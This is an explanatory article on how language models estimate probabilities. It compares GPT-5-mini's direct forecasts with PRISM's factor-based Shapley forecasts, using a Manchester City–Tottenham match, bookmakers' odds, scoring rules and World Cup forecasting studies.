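# Do language models' direct probability estimates rest on impressions? A comparison with factor-based forecasts

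## Direct and factor-based probability estimates

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can estimate the probability of an uncertain event, such as a football team winning, a borrower defaulting or the price of a crop rising. The two main ways of getting this estimate can give different answers. Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, tried both on Tottenham's 2025 match at Manchester City, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and a press report published before kick-off. For the direct estimate, they gave the model the report and asked how likely Manchester City was to win. It returned a number between 0 and 1 and a short rationale, meaning the reasons a model writes beside its estimate.

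The other method used many questions, and began by having the model summarise the report under five headings: squad quality, head-to-head record, recent form, player availability and fitness, and external conditions. The researchers then asked the model questions in pairs. The first question in each pair gave some background and asked for the home team's chances on a scale from 1 to 10. The second added one of the summaries as new information and asked whether the score should change. A formula used the answers to compute each heading's contribution, then computed a probability from the contributions. City's estimated chance of winning was 0.65 from the single question and 0.44 from the formula.

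A direct estimate is a probability, such as 0.65, that the model states in answer to a single question about an event. A factor is a named consideration that bears on the outcome, such as a team's recent form or player availability. In a factor-based forecast, the model judges factors separately, and a formula combines those judgments into a probability.

The two procedures also differed in input and scale. The direct question came with the raw report and a scale from 0 to 1, while the paired questions came with the model's own summaries and a scale from 1 to 10. Any of these differences could cause a gap between the two answers.

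### Adding on the log-odds scale

The formula adds up contributions in log-odds rather than percentage points. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). They are zero for an even chance, positive for probabilities above 0.5 and negative for those below. For example, a probability of 0.65 gives odds of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and log-odds of +0.62. A probability of 0.44 gives odds of 0.44/0.56, or about 0.79, and log-odds of −0.24. Log-odds of x convert back to a probability of 1/(1+e^−x).

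Adding percentage points for each factor can push a forecast above 100%. If good news about injuries raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the same ten points would take a team at 95% to 105%. Adding log-odds avoids this, because any finite total corresponds to a probability below 100%. The same news can then add the same amount at any starting probability. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance to 73% and a 95% chance to 98%.

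Adding up the factors also has a basis in probability theory. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event won't. When two pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add. But if the summaries of recent form and squad quality both draw on the same big win, they aren't independent, and adding them counts that win twice. This is why Nan and colleagues ask for factors that do not overlap.

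The sum also needs somewhere to start. The base log-odds are the value before any factor comes in, so that

log-odds of the forecast = base log-odds + sum of the contributions.

In the football match, the five contributions alone add up to −0.24, so the base was zero, a starting chance of 50%. This convenient default overstates an evenly matched side's chance of winning, because football has draws. If a quarter of matches end level, two equal sides on neutral ground each win less than 40% of the time.

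Nan and colleagues also forecast strokes from patient records, where the base strongly affects the result. Their reference person is a 40-year-old man without hypertension or heart disease, to whom they assign a 1% chance of a stroke, or −4.60 in log-odds. For an 82-year-old woman who smokes and has both conditions, hypertension adds 1.64, age 1.17, smoking 0.85 and heart disease 0.66, while being female subtracts 0.08. Adding these contributions, which sum to 4.24, to the base gives −0.36, or a forecast of about 41%.

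### Where the weights come from

A factor's weight is how much it moves that total. Methods that look alike on the page get their weights from quite different places.

PRISM, by Nan and colleagues, uses elicited weights, which it computes from the model's own judgments of the case at hand, with no fitting. Each weight is a Shapley value, a measure from game theory of a factor's average effect on the estimate when it is added to varying sets of the other factors. To weigh recent form, for example, PRISM shuffles the factors and takes those that come before recent form as the background. The model judges the case without recent form and then with it. PRISM converts both answers to log-odds, subtracts the first from the second, and averages the differences over repeated shuffles. Because the background changes, a weight can depend on the other facts of the case. In the loan data, a loan above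 $30,000 added less to the estimated risk of default when the borrower earned more than $120,000 a year.

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also elicits weights but keeps the judgments more separate by showing the model each piece of evidence without the others. For a question with a fixed list of answers, the model states in words how strongly that piece supports each answer. A preset scheme converts the words into likelihoods, and Bayes' rule combines these with a prior, which serves as the base. When several pieces of evidence share a source, the method keeps only one, to avoid the double counting described above.

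Fitted weights come from a regression, so they depend on the data used to fit it. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fits its weights to the language model's own answers on many invented cases. Each case describes a decision, such as approving a loan, by factors that are either favourable or unfavourable. With up to eight factors, the model assesses every combination, at most 256; with more, it assesses 256 drawn at random. It answers in one of seven phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". An algorithm then jointly estimates the number each phrase stands for and the weights of a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up factors in log-odds. The result is a compact description of how the model decides, which a user can edit. In one loan example, setting the weight on credit history to zero raised the probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%.

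Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, run the same kind of regression against real outcomes. Their model proposes rules in plain language, such as rules for spotting fake reviews, and then judges whether each rule points to yes, points to no or doesn't apply in each training case. The regression learns each rule's weight from the true labels. In one version of the football system in Liang's *From Score Matrices to Football-Aware Match-State Simulation* (2026), a language model rates each side's attack and defence relative to that team's usual level, and the only learned weight is a multiplier that converts these ratings into changes in expected goals.

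This distinction matters for any claim about reputation. Suppose a model overrates famous clubs. A regression on its answers will reproduce that bias, and more answers will only make the estimate of it more precise. Elicited weights can carry the same bias, spread across several factors, because the model that overrates the club also judges its "squad quality". Only weights fitted to real outcomes add evidence from outside the model that can contradict its judgments, although Chen and colleagues also compute their prior from historical figures when reliable ones exist. Fitting weights to outcomes requires past cases with known results, and Nan and colleagues designed PRISM for tasks where such data are missing.

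### Scoring a forecast

The result of one match cannot show whether 0.65 or 0.44 was the better forecast, because an event with a 65% chance fails to happen about one time in three. Judging a method requires scoring many forecasts, and the usual scores measure different things.

The Brier score is the average squared error of probability forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Because a Brier score means little without a baseline, the paper compares each model with a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of the event. This forecast uses no information about individual questions, but it can still score well when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 22% of borrowers default, stating 22%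 for every borrower gives a Brier score of 0.17, well below the 0.25 for always stating 50%.

Football forecasts are often scored on a wider scale than yes/no forecasts, because a match has three possible outcomes. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected direct estimates from seven models for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup and scored them by adding the squared errors for home win, draw and away win. A perfect forecast scores 0, one that gives each outcome a probability of one third scores 2/3, and the worst possible forecast scores 2. A score of 0.5 is therefore respectable on this scale, though it would be very poor on the yes/no scale.

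*When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.719 for a language model's direct estimates of credit default among 2,000 clients. This means that a randomly chosen client who defaulted has about a 72% chance of having a higher estimate than a randomly chosen client who didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often events happen, so about 60% of the events given a 60% chance should occur. In the World Cup study, the average probability of a draw was 24.7%, and 27.9% of matches ended in a draw. The forecasts may have slightly underestimated draws, but the 95% interval for the gap is wide, from 12.5 points too low to 4.9 points too high, because even a whole tournament is a small sample for measuring calibration.

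AUROC measures only ranking, so a forecast can rank well and still be badly calibrated, as the stroke forecasts show. Besides the 1% base, Nan and colleagues report a base of 0.1%, which they got by asking the model about the reference person five times and averaging its answers. With this base, the 82-year-old's forecast drops from 41% to about 6%. Every other patient's forecast falls by the same amount in log-odds, so the order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same, as Nan and colleagues point out. A doctor choosing whom to examine first could use either set of forecasts equally well, but one telling the patient her risk would give a very different answer. The constant 22% forecast for borrowers has the opposite fault. It is perfectly calibrated on average, but it can't be used to rank borrowers because it is the same for all of them.

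Sports forecasts can also be compared with an outside standard, the market probability, which is the probability implied by bookmakers' odds after their margin is removed. Suppose a bookmaker pays 1.80 for each unit staked on a home win, 3.80 on a draw and 4.50 on an away win. The inverses of these odds are 0.556, 0.263 and 0.222, which add up to 1.041. The excess over 1 is the margin. Dividing 0.556 by 1.041 gives the home win a probability of 53%. Bookmakers' odds already reflect how strong people think each team is, so they are a useful check on a model that may be relying on the same impressions.

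### What would count as an impression

Nan and colleagues wrote that direct prompting in their football study "tends to rely on overall impressions", usually the assumption that the stronger team will win. This claim is hard to test as stated, because stronger teams do win more often and a good forecaster would take strength into account. Relying on strength is an error only when a forecast gives it too much weight.

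The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model offers a way to tell when a judge relies too much on a cue. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats a judgment as a weighted sum of cues, which lets one compare the judge's weights with how well the same cues predict outcomes. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies this distinction between a cue's validity and a judge's use of it to language models. A 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth found that human judges systematically misweight cues, so the error would not be unique to language models if they made it too.

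A reputational cue is information carried by a name or by general standing, such as being known as a strong team. An impression is an overall judgment that gives such a cue more weight than its predictive value warrants. We can test for one by running two regressions on the same matches, controlling for the same other factors, with one predicting the results and the other predicting the model's estimates. Suppose that, with form, fitness and the other factors held equal, being the famous side adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning, which means a 57% chance in an otherwise even match. If fame also adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the model's estimates, the model is using reputation correctly. If it adds 0.8, the model gives a 69% chance to teams that win 57% of the time, and the extra 0.5 is the excess weight that makes its judgment an impression.

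A few problems can make the comparison misleading. Fame is a proxy for facts that a match report leaves out, such as the depth of a squad, so its proper weight depends on what other information the model has. A model may also give too much weight to every factor, including injuries and form, which is general overconfidence more than a particular bias toward famous names. Blinding, which means hiding or replacing names so that the model must judge from the supplied facts, can show that a name changes the estimate. That doesn't establish an error, because a name that carries real information should change the estimate. If a model gives reputation too little weight, a procedure that reduces that weight further will make the forecasts worse.

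There are three main views of how direct estimates use reputation. The first, which grew out of the football study, is that they favour the side with the bigger reputation even when the details of the match suggest a different result. The second is that reputation is good evidence and that direct estimates already use it well. The third, which the work of Yang and colleagues supports, is that language models are better at judging single factors than at combining them, so forecasters should fit the weights to real outcomes instead of asking the model for them.

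## First view: direct estimates follow the stronger team's reputation

Both Manchester City forecasts came from GPT-5-mini and the same press report. The rationale given with the direct estimate also covers much the same facts as the factor summaries: City's better squad, their missing midfielders and their mixed recent record against Tottenham. Yet the direct estimate was 21 points higher. The argument for the first view is that, if the facts were the same, something else must have raised the estimate, most obviously City's reputation as the stronger team. The strength of this inference depends on how PRISM turns the facts into a number.

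### How PRISM computes a forecast

For texts such as match reports, Nan and colleagues also use a language model to choose the factors, asking it for the smallest set of headings that covers the task without overlap.

Each pair of scores comes from a single query. Suppose the factor is player availability, and the shuffle puts squad quality and head-to-head record before it. The model reads the team names, the venue and the summaries of those two factors, then scores the home team's chances from 1 to 10. It then reads the injury news and either changes the score or repeats it. If the score goes from 7 to 6, and these scores stand for probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0.41, a change of −0.44. In other shuffles, the background may include none or all of the other factors.

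The average over the shuffles approximates the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to share out what a group of players earns together. For factor i, out of m factors, the exact value is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here S is a set of factors that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of factors in it. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. The term f(S) is the model's estimate, in log-odds, given only the factors in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of all the factors in which exactly those in S come before i.

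With five factors, each one has 16 possible backgrounds. The empty background and the one with all four other factors each have a weight of 1/5. The four backgrounds with one factor get 1/20 each, the six with two factors get 1/30 each, and the four with three factors get 1/20 each. Each size of background therefore counts for a fifth of the total, so what a factor adds on its own counts as much as what it adds to the other four. Covering every background for every factor would take 80 queries per match, so PRISM samples them. Even with sampling, the method is slow. One apple price forecast, with seven factors and five sampled backgrounds for each, took about 330 seconds.

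Nan and colleagues use the difference between two scores because direct estimates are noisy. They cite a 2025 finding by Nafar and colleagues that models can give conflicting answers when asked whether an event will happen and whether it won't. They argue that a model may get both estimates wrong and still get the relation between them right, and they point to earlier studies in which models were more reliable at ranking and comparing than at giving absolute numbers. Asking for both scores in one query should help, because anything that raises or lowers the model's scores in that query affects both and cancels out in the difference.

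This is plausible, but the evidence from ranking supports only half of it. To rank two items, a model only has to get the direction of the difference right. PRISM also uses the size of each difference and adds several together. A model that always counts injuries against a team, but overestimates their effect by a factor of two, would rank injured and healthy teams correctly and still give poor probabilities.

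### The ten matches

For the football study, Nan and colleagues randomly chose ten English matches from 2025 and took the previews from the website Football365. They used GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI had released shortly before the matches, so that the model could not have learned the results in training. For each match, they asked it whether the home team would win. Home teams won five of the ten matches, drew two and lost three.

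PRISM did well on the three matches the home team lost, giving each a low probability of a home win. It missed three of the five home wins, giving only the other two more than 0.7. It gave both draws between 0.5 and 0.6. A draw counts as a "no" here because the home team didn't win, so a forecast of 0.55 has a Brier score of 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

The researchers plotted PRISM's forecasts beside the direct ones and gave no Brier score or AUROC for either. With only ten matches, such scores would have provided little evidence. Five wins and five other results make 25 pairs of a win and a non-win. To show at the 5% level that it ranks matches better than chance, a method would have to give the win a higher probability in at least 23 of those pairs. Showing that one method ranks matches better than another is usually even harder.

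Straight after these results, Nan and colleagues state in the main text that reliance on impressions is a tendency across the study, citing the Manchester City match as an example. They write more cautiously beneath the example that the model "may rely on impressions". The cautious version fits the evidence better. They give no measure of how strong the teams in the ten matches were, so readers can't check whether the direct estimates generally rose with team strength, let alone whether they rose by more than they should have.

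### Manchester City against Tottenham

That leaves the worked example to carry most of the argument. PRISM's five contributions for the match were as follows.

| Factor | Main content of the summary | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Squad quality | City deeper overall; Tottenham dangerous up front but less consistent last season | +0.47 |
| Head-to-head record | City had won only 4 of the last 12 meetings and lost one of them 4–0 | −0.41 |
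| Recent form | Both teams won their opening match; City had a bad run the season before | +0.15 |
| Player availability and fitness | Two City midfielders and three Tottenham players out; two doubts on each side | −0.45 |
| External conditions | Early Saturday kick-off | 0.00 |
| **Sum** | | **−0.24** |

The direct rationale includes City's missing midfielders and their awkward record against Tottenham, but still has City as favourites at home. Human experts can also list every reason for doubt and then give the answer they would have given anyway. In PRISM's sum for the match, which City lost 2–0, the missing midfielders and the record against Tottenham outweigh City's better squad and form.

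The preview slightly strengthens this view. Football365's *Man City vs Tottenham prediction, expected line-ups, how to watch and stats* contains the same facts as the summaries and is almost certainly the text that GPT-5-mini read. It suggests that City might struggle against Tottenham's new attack and ends by recommending a bet on Tottenham, whose price it calls "incredibly appealing". It doesn't give the bookmakers' odds. If the model read the whole preview, it made City clear favourites even though the text leaned towards Tottenham, so its estimate probably drew on information about the two clubs from its training.

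To support the first view, though, the gap between 0.65 and 0.44 has to come from giving that knowledge too much weight.

### The starting value

Every PRISM question about this match began with the names of both teams and the fact that City were at home. Both scores in a pair therefore reflect whatever the model associates with those names. If the names add the same amount to the log-odds of both scores, subtracting one from the other removes that amount.

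Reputation can still have some effect after the subtraction, because the model rates squad quality with the team identified. A point on the scale is also worth more in log-odds near the ends than in the middle, so a team that the model already rates highly can have larger contributions. But the subtraction removes most of GPT-5-mini's prior view of the two clubs, and the base log-odds replace it. For this match the base was zero, so PRISM gave Manchester City a 50% chance at home to Tottenham before it took the details into account.

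A property of Shapley values shows what this replacement does. Take one ordering of the five factors and reveal them to the model one at a time. Its log-odds move from the estimate with no factors to the estimate with all five, so the five changes must add up to the difference between those two estimates. This is true of every ordering, and so it is true of the average. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same facts,

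estimate with all factors = estimate with no factors + sum of the contributions.

Nan and colleagues prove a version of this and note that it doesn't carry over easily to language models, which state their probabilities in generated text. It is still a useful approximation. If GPT-5-mini were perfectly consistent and PRISM used every background, PRISM would return the model's direct estimate from the five summaries when it started from the model's own no-factor estimate. It could return a different estimate only if it started from a different value.

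The City numbers are compatible with this. A probability of 0.65 is +0.62 in log-odds. Removing PRISM's contributions, which total −0.24, leaves +0.86, or a 70% chance. If GPT-5-mini would have given City 70% from the names and the venue alone, then its direct estimate of 65% already includes the full effect of the injuries, the head-to-head record and everything else in the table, and the model did not ignore those details in favour of City's reputation.

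Nan and colleagues don't report a names-only estimate, so this remains a possibility. It would be easy to check by asking GPT-5-mini for City's chance without the report. An answer near 65% would mean that the details had no net effect on the direct estimate, as the first view suggests, while one near 70% would mean that they had their full effect. The researchers may already have the data, because on average one shuffle in five puts the factor under study first, and in those cases the first question of the pair contains only the names and the venue. The formal algorithm in their appendix also uses the model's estimate with no factors as the base, though the main text allows a base of zero when no prior knowledge is available.

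A second check would be to have the model answer the direct question from the five summaries instead of the original report. Nan and colleagues did this in their apple price study but not for football, where they judged the reports short enough to use whole. Without this check, part of the 21-point gap could come from what the model left out of the summaries.

A starting value of 50% would also make direct estimates look biased towards strong teams when they aren't. If a model used reputation perfectly, and the injuries, form and other details were all neutral, it would directly estimate 70% for a home team with a true 70% chance and 25% for one with a true 25% chance. PRISM would forecast 50% for both. The direct estimates would be correct, but they would favour the stronger team more than PRISM's forecasts do.

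The league's home-win rate might be a more realistic base for the forecast. In the season before this match, home teams won 155 of 380 Premier League matches, or 40.8%, according to FISO's *Premier League Scoring Trends*. That was unusually low. BBC Sport's *Crumbling fortresses*, written during that season, reports that the only Premier League season with a lower share of home wins was 2020–21, when teams played largely without crowds. Giles's *Is the decrease in home wins in the Premier League the new normal?* gives an average of 46% for the seasons before. The next table adds PRISM's contributions to each of these starting values.

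| Starting chance of a City win | Where it comes from | Forecast after adding −0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | Home wins in 2024/25 (FISO) | 35% |
| 44% | Home wins in the first 250 matches of 2025/26 (FISO) | 38% |
| 46% | Average before 2024/25 (Giles) | 40% |
| 50% | Base log-odds of zero | 44% |
| 70% | Value needed to reproduce the direct estimate | 65% |

Using the league's real home-win rates lowers the forecast further, to as little as 35%. Those rates describe an average home team playing an average visitor, but City had finished above Tottenham for years. These contributions give a sensible forecast only if the base includes how good the two teams are, which is the information the paired questions removed.

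### What went into the contributions

The contributions are also not precise to two decimal places. Nan and colleagues do not state how they turn a score from 1 to 10 into a probability. The natural guess is that they divide by ten, although a score of 10 would then need adjusting because the log-odds of a 100% chance are infinite. Under this rule, going from 5 to 6 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and going from 6 to 7 adds 0.44. Other simple rules give similar steps. For example, if a score of 6 stood for 0.55, the middle of its tenth of the scale, going from 5 to 6 would add 0.40.

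The three large contributions in the City match, +0.47, −0.41 and −0.45, are therefore each about one point on the model's scale. The same step seems to appear in the paper's four worked loan cases, where 24 of the 30 nonzero contributions have a size between 0.38 and 0.55.

If the model had left its score unchanged when it read the head-to-head record, the sum would have been +0.17 and PRISM's forecast would have been 54%, not 44%. Leaving it unchanged for the injury news instead would have given 55%. So almost half of the gap between the two forecasts depends on whether the model lowered its score by one point for a single factor. The instructions make such jumps more likely, because the model must give a new score if the information directly affects the estimate and repeat the old one if it doesn't, and a ten-point scale has no separate score for a small effect. Averaging over backgrounds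 can produce intermediate values, such as the +0.15 for recent form, but only if the model changes its score in some backgrounds and not in others.

The direct estimate may also be coarse. In their hospital study, Nan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1-mini often gave 0.35 or 0.65 to quite different patients. GPT-5-mini is a different model, but its 0.65 for City could similarly be a stock figure for a moderate favourite. The paper shows one direct answer for this match and doesn't report how much the answer changed when the researchers repeated the question.

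Home advantage is a further problem. In the appendix, the researchers write that it raised City's forecast and that it helped less with key midfielders missing. But their chart of the contributions has no entry for it, and the five entries already give 0.44 without it. The venue appeared in both questions of every pair, so its effect should mostly have cancelled, along with that of the names. The calculation starts at 50%, which is somewhat higher than the average home team's chance, so it doesn't put home teams in general at a disadvantage. But it leaves out the particular advantage that the appendix describes.

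The summaries also have some smaller faults when compared with the preview. The head-to-head summary includes City's four wins in 12 meetings but omits that Tottenham had won only two of their last 11 visits to City's ground, the Etihad Stadium, which points the other way. Football365 also explains that both of Tottenham's wins over City the previous autumn came during a slump in which City lost six matches out of seven. The summaries list the two wins under head-to-head record and the slump under recent form, so one bad autumn is counted twice in the forecast. PRISM's choice of factors is meant to avoid this kind of overlap.

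The form summary also misstates the score of Tottenham's opening win as 3–1. Tottenham beat Burnley 3–0, as the match preview in beIN Sports' *The Numbers Game* (2025) records. Football365 mentions only that Tottenham scored three, and the only 3–1 score it gives is for Nottingham Forest against Brentford, in a paragraph about the referee. The mistake probably made little difference, since a 3–1 win is about as encouraging as a 3–0 win.

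The preview's omissions probably mattered more. City had been unbeaten in the league since the start of April, with eight wins and two draws, and had taken more points in that time than any other team. Tottenham had not won any of their last 11 league matches against teams that weren't newly promoted. The beIN Sports article includes these facts, which are ordinary evidence about recent form, but a summary based only on Football365 could not include them.

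The injury factor is harder to judge. Tottenham had three players out and two doubtful, while City had two out and two doubtful, so a simple count favours City slightly. But PRISM subtracted 0.45 from City's log-odds, which the researchers attribute to City's absences in midfield. That may be right, since a count treats every absence alike and Rodri was one of the best midfielders in the world. The size of the effect is the model's judgement, though, just as the direct estimate is.

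### The bookmakers' estimate

The model's estimate can be compared with bookmakers' odds for the match. Fox Sports' *Manchester City vs. Tottenham Hotspur* (2025) lists City at −191, the draw at +357 and Tottenham at +463. In this American notation, a bettor stakes 191 to win 100 at −191, and stakes 100 to win 357 at +357. The odds correspond to probabilities of 65.6%, 21.9% and 17.8%, which add up to 105.3% because they include the bookmaker's margin. Scaling them to total 100% gives 62% for City, 21% for the draw and 17% for Tottenham.

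The closing odds, the last ones before kick-off, were similar. theScore's *Tottenham Hotspur @ Manchester City on August 23, 2025* (2025) lists closing odds of 1.57 for City, which imply a 64% chance of winning before the bookmaker's margin is removed. It lists no odds for a draw or a Tottenham win, so the margin is unknown, but removing one the same size as in the Fox Sports odds would leave about 60%. According to beIN Sports, City won 61.7% of 10,000 simulations of the match by the sports data company Opta.

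The direct estimate of 65% was about 3 points above the market probability of 62%, and PRISM's 44% was about 18 points below it. If GPT-5-mini gave City's name too much weight in this match, the excess relative to the market was small, at 0.12 in log-odds, compared with PRISM's shortfall of 0.74. The forecast would have to start from 68% for PRISM's contributions to bring it to 62%.

A defender of the first view can reply that reputation affects bettors too. Fox Sports lists 93% of bets and 86% of the money on City, which gives a bookmaker some reason to shorten City's odds. The Opta figure isn't an independent check on the odds if its simulations use them as an input. Still, the bias would have to be large for PRISM's forecast to be the more accurate one. The midpoint between the two forecasts is 54.5%, so City's real chance would have to be below that, which is nearly 8 points lower than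 the market probability.

The best evidence for this view is probably Tottenham's recent record at the Etihad. They had drawn 3–3 there in 2023/24 and won 4–0 in 2024/25, and the 2–0 win made it three seasons unbeaten, according to the Premier League's *Spurs maintain perfect start under Frank with win at Man City*. Perhaps Tottenham's style of play troubled City, and perhaps both the model and the bookmakers gave this too little weight. But two earlier matches are very little evidence, especially as Tottenham had a new manager by August 2025.

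The rest of the season gives no sign that people had overrated City before this match. City finished second, with 23 wins from 38 matches, and Tottenham finished 17th out of 20, according to the final table on theScore. No forecaster knew this in August, and the table includes the match itself, but it still suggests that a 65% chance for City at home was a reasonable estimate.

### How much one result can show

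City's defeat is the most persuasive part of the example. Nan and colleagues write that it fits PRISM's assessment better, which is true, but only slightly. PRISM put the chance that City would fail to win at 56%, and the direct estimate put it at 35%, so the result was 1.6 times as likely under PRISM's forecast. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts were equally likely to be right should raise the chance that PRISM's was the right one from 50% to about 62%. Someone who had seen the odds would have started well below 50%.

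The match shows how much chance was involved. City had 61% of the possession and four shots on target to Tottenham's five. According to the Premier League report, City were below their usual standard and conceded the second goal through sloppy play. Rodri, whom the preview had listed as out, came on in the 75th minute. City's defeat therefore can't confirm the particular reasons behind the 44% forecast, though none of this makes the forecast a bad one.

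The Brier score allows us to calculate how many matches it would take to tell the two forecasts apart. If City win, the direct estimate scores 0.123 and PRISM's forecast scores 0.314, so the direct estimate is better by 0.191. If City don't win, the scores are 0.423 and 0.194, and PRISM's forecast is better by 0.229. Now suppose that 0.65 is exactly right. The average advantage of the direct estimate is then

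0.65 × 0.191 − 0.35 × 0.229 = 0.044

per match, which is the square of the 0.21 gap between the forecasts. The advantage varies from match to match with a standard deviation of 0.200, more than four times its average, so a few lucky results can easily hide it.

A study should have a good chance of detecting a real difference and a small chance of reporting a false one. The usual targets are 80% for the first, called the power, and 5% for the second. For a two-sided test these correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors, and the number of matches is

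n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.200 / 0.044)² ≈ 160.

This is about 16 full rounds of Premier League matches, and it assumes that the two methods differ by 21 points every time. If they differed by half as much, it would take about 650 matches. The number also grows if the direct estimate is only approximately right. If City's true chance was the market's 62%, the average advantage falls to 0.033 and it would take about 300 matches. Even the 104 matches of the World Cup study would be too few.

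Ten matches are far too few to show which forecast is more accurate. If all ten had the same two forecasts as the City match, and 0.65 was the true probability each time, a test would detect the difference only about one time in ten. The less accurate forecast would get the better Brier score whenever home teams won five or fewer of the ten matches, which would happen about one time in four, and home teams won five in the football study.

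Comparing the forecasts with market probabilities would require fewer matches than comparing them with results, because odds are much less noisy. Odds for all ten original matches could show whether the direct estimates were too high for the favourites or PRISM's were too low. The comparison would be only as reliable as the odds, but it would cover the whole study instead of one match.

No such comparison or replication of the football study seems to have appeared. Nan and colleagues posted their paper on 14 January 2026, and that version appears to be the only one. *PRISM* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with a similar name, describes a separate system rather than a follow-up. That system predicts events from news, using a language model only to extract the factors and a statistical model to produce the probability.

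## Second view: team strength is good evidence and direct estimates use it well

According to the second view, a forecaster who relies on team strength is usually right to do so, because few other facts about a match predict its result as well. On this view, the direct estimate for Manchester City, about three points above the market probability, was reasonable even though City lost. A probability can be accurate even if its rationale seems careless, for example because it lists a favourite's missing players and backs the favourite anyway. Testing whether such probabilities are accurate requires comparing many forecasts with their results.

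Psychologists have studied for about twenty years how well people can forecast from reputation alone. Researchers have more recently asked whether language models give reputation the right weight, and most of the evidence comes from the 2026 World Cup.

### Forecasting from names alone

For *Predicting Wimbledon 2005 tennis results by mere player name recognition*, Scheibehenne and Bröder (2007) asked 184 people in Berlin's parks and tennis clubs which of the 128 players in the men's singles they had heard of. The 79 amateur tennis players recognised 50 names on average, and the 105 laypeople only 11. Scheibehenne and Bröder then ranked the Wimbledon players by how many people recognised them and picked the better-known player to win each of the 127 matches.

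| Rule for picking the winner | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Better known to laypeople | 67% |
| Better known to amateur players | 68% |
| Better known to all participants | 70% |
| Higher in the official ranking for the past 52 weeks | 69% |
| Higher in the official ranking for the calendar year | 70% |
| Higher Wimbledon seeding | 54% |
| Favourite in the betting odds | 79% |

The seedings did badly mainly because Wimbledon seeds only 32 players, which left 42 matches to a guess. Name recognition predicted results as well as the official rankings did. Only the odds did clearly better, partly because bookmakers update them during the tournament.

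Fame helps predict results because it comes largely from winning. Herzog and Hertwig (2011), in *The wisdom of ignorant crowds*, point out that the media mention successful players more often, so people are more likely to have heard of them. For the 2006 World Cup, 113 people at the University of Basel marked which members of the 32 squads they knew, and the researchers predicted a win for the team with the better-known players in each of the 48 group matches. Across the three football and two tennis tournaments they examined, picks based on recognition did about as well as picks based on official rankings, though not as well as betting odds. Wunderlich (2016), in *Analysis of the predictive qualities of betting odds and FIFA World Ranking*, also notes that odds outperformed rankings at the 2008 European Championship.

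Herzog and Hertwig also combined the cues. Adding recognition improved the forecasts based on rankings but not those based on odds. Fame therefore seems to contain information that rankings lack and that bookmakers already use. A forecaster who knows the rankings should give a famous name some extra weight, unless they also know the odds.

Similar results have come from club football. Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds (2011), in *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, found that Turkish students who knew very little about English football predicted its results by choosing teams or cities they had heard of, and did about as well as English students. Knowledge can still help. Herzog and Hertwig list Pachur and Biele's (2007) study of forecasts for the 2004 European Championship, *Forecasting from ignorance*, among those in which experts beat novices.

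The cue fails in some predictable situations. It cannot be used when a person knows both names or neither, and Scheibehenne and Bröder's participants forecast poorly when they recognised neither player. Fame can also outlast ability. People still know Björn Borg's name long after his career ended. Serwe and Frings (2006), in *Who will win Wimbledon?*, tested recognition at the 2003 tournament because players' quality rises and falls, and recognition still predicted results. For shares, Scheibehenne and Bröder cite one study in which recognition of company names was a good way to pick shares in a rising market, but another in which it failed in a falling one.

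Unlike these participants, a language model has read about every team at a World Cup. Like an expert who recognises every name, it has to judge how good each team is. Hit rates also measure only how often someone picks the winner. Someone could pick the winner 70% of the time from the teams' names and still forecast badly by claiming to be 95% sure each time, which is the kind of error the first view is about.

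### The World Cup forecasts

Schröder and colleagues designed their World Cup study to separate what models learned in training from what they look up. Every prompt gave the competition, stage, kick-off time, venue and teams, but no rankings, form, injuries or odds. The models could search the web for half of the forecasts but not for the rest. The forecasts made without search are close to the names-only estimate missing from the Manchester City example.

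Each of the seven models forecast each of the 104 matches under both conditions, at three times (before the stage began, 24 hours before kick-off and two hours before kick-off), and with two versions of the instructions. One version asked for the most likely score first and the other asked for the probabilities first, but the order made no measurable difference to accuracy. Schröder and colleagues recorded all 8,736 forecasts, 12 per model for each match, before kick-off.

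At 24 hours before kick-off, the average Brier score was 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it. The gain of 0.023 has a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.040, so search probably helped a little. Averaged over both conditions, the models' scores ranged from 0.506 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.546 for Mistral Large. No difference between any two models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

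A forecaster who knows nothing about the teams provides a baseline for judging the score of 0.535. According to Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDCUP ARENA*, the most common result accounted for 45% of the matches and draws for a little over a quarter. Someone who knew these frequencies in advance and gave them as the forecast for every match would have scored about 0.65. The bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498. So the models without search, using only what they remembered, covered about three quarters of the distance from the baseline to the bookmakers' score. With search they covered about nine tenths.

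Late news added very little, as the forecasts with search improved by only 0.002 between 24 hours and two hours before kick-off, when reports of injuries and line-ups arrive. Search helped most in the round of 32, with a benefit of 0.061, probably because the models without search had no information about the group matches the teams had just played.

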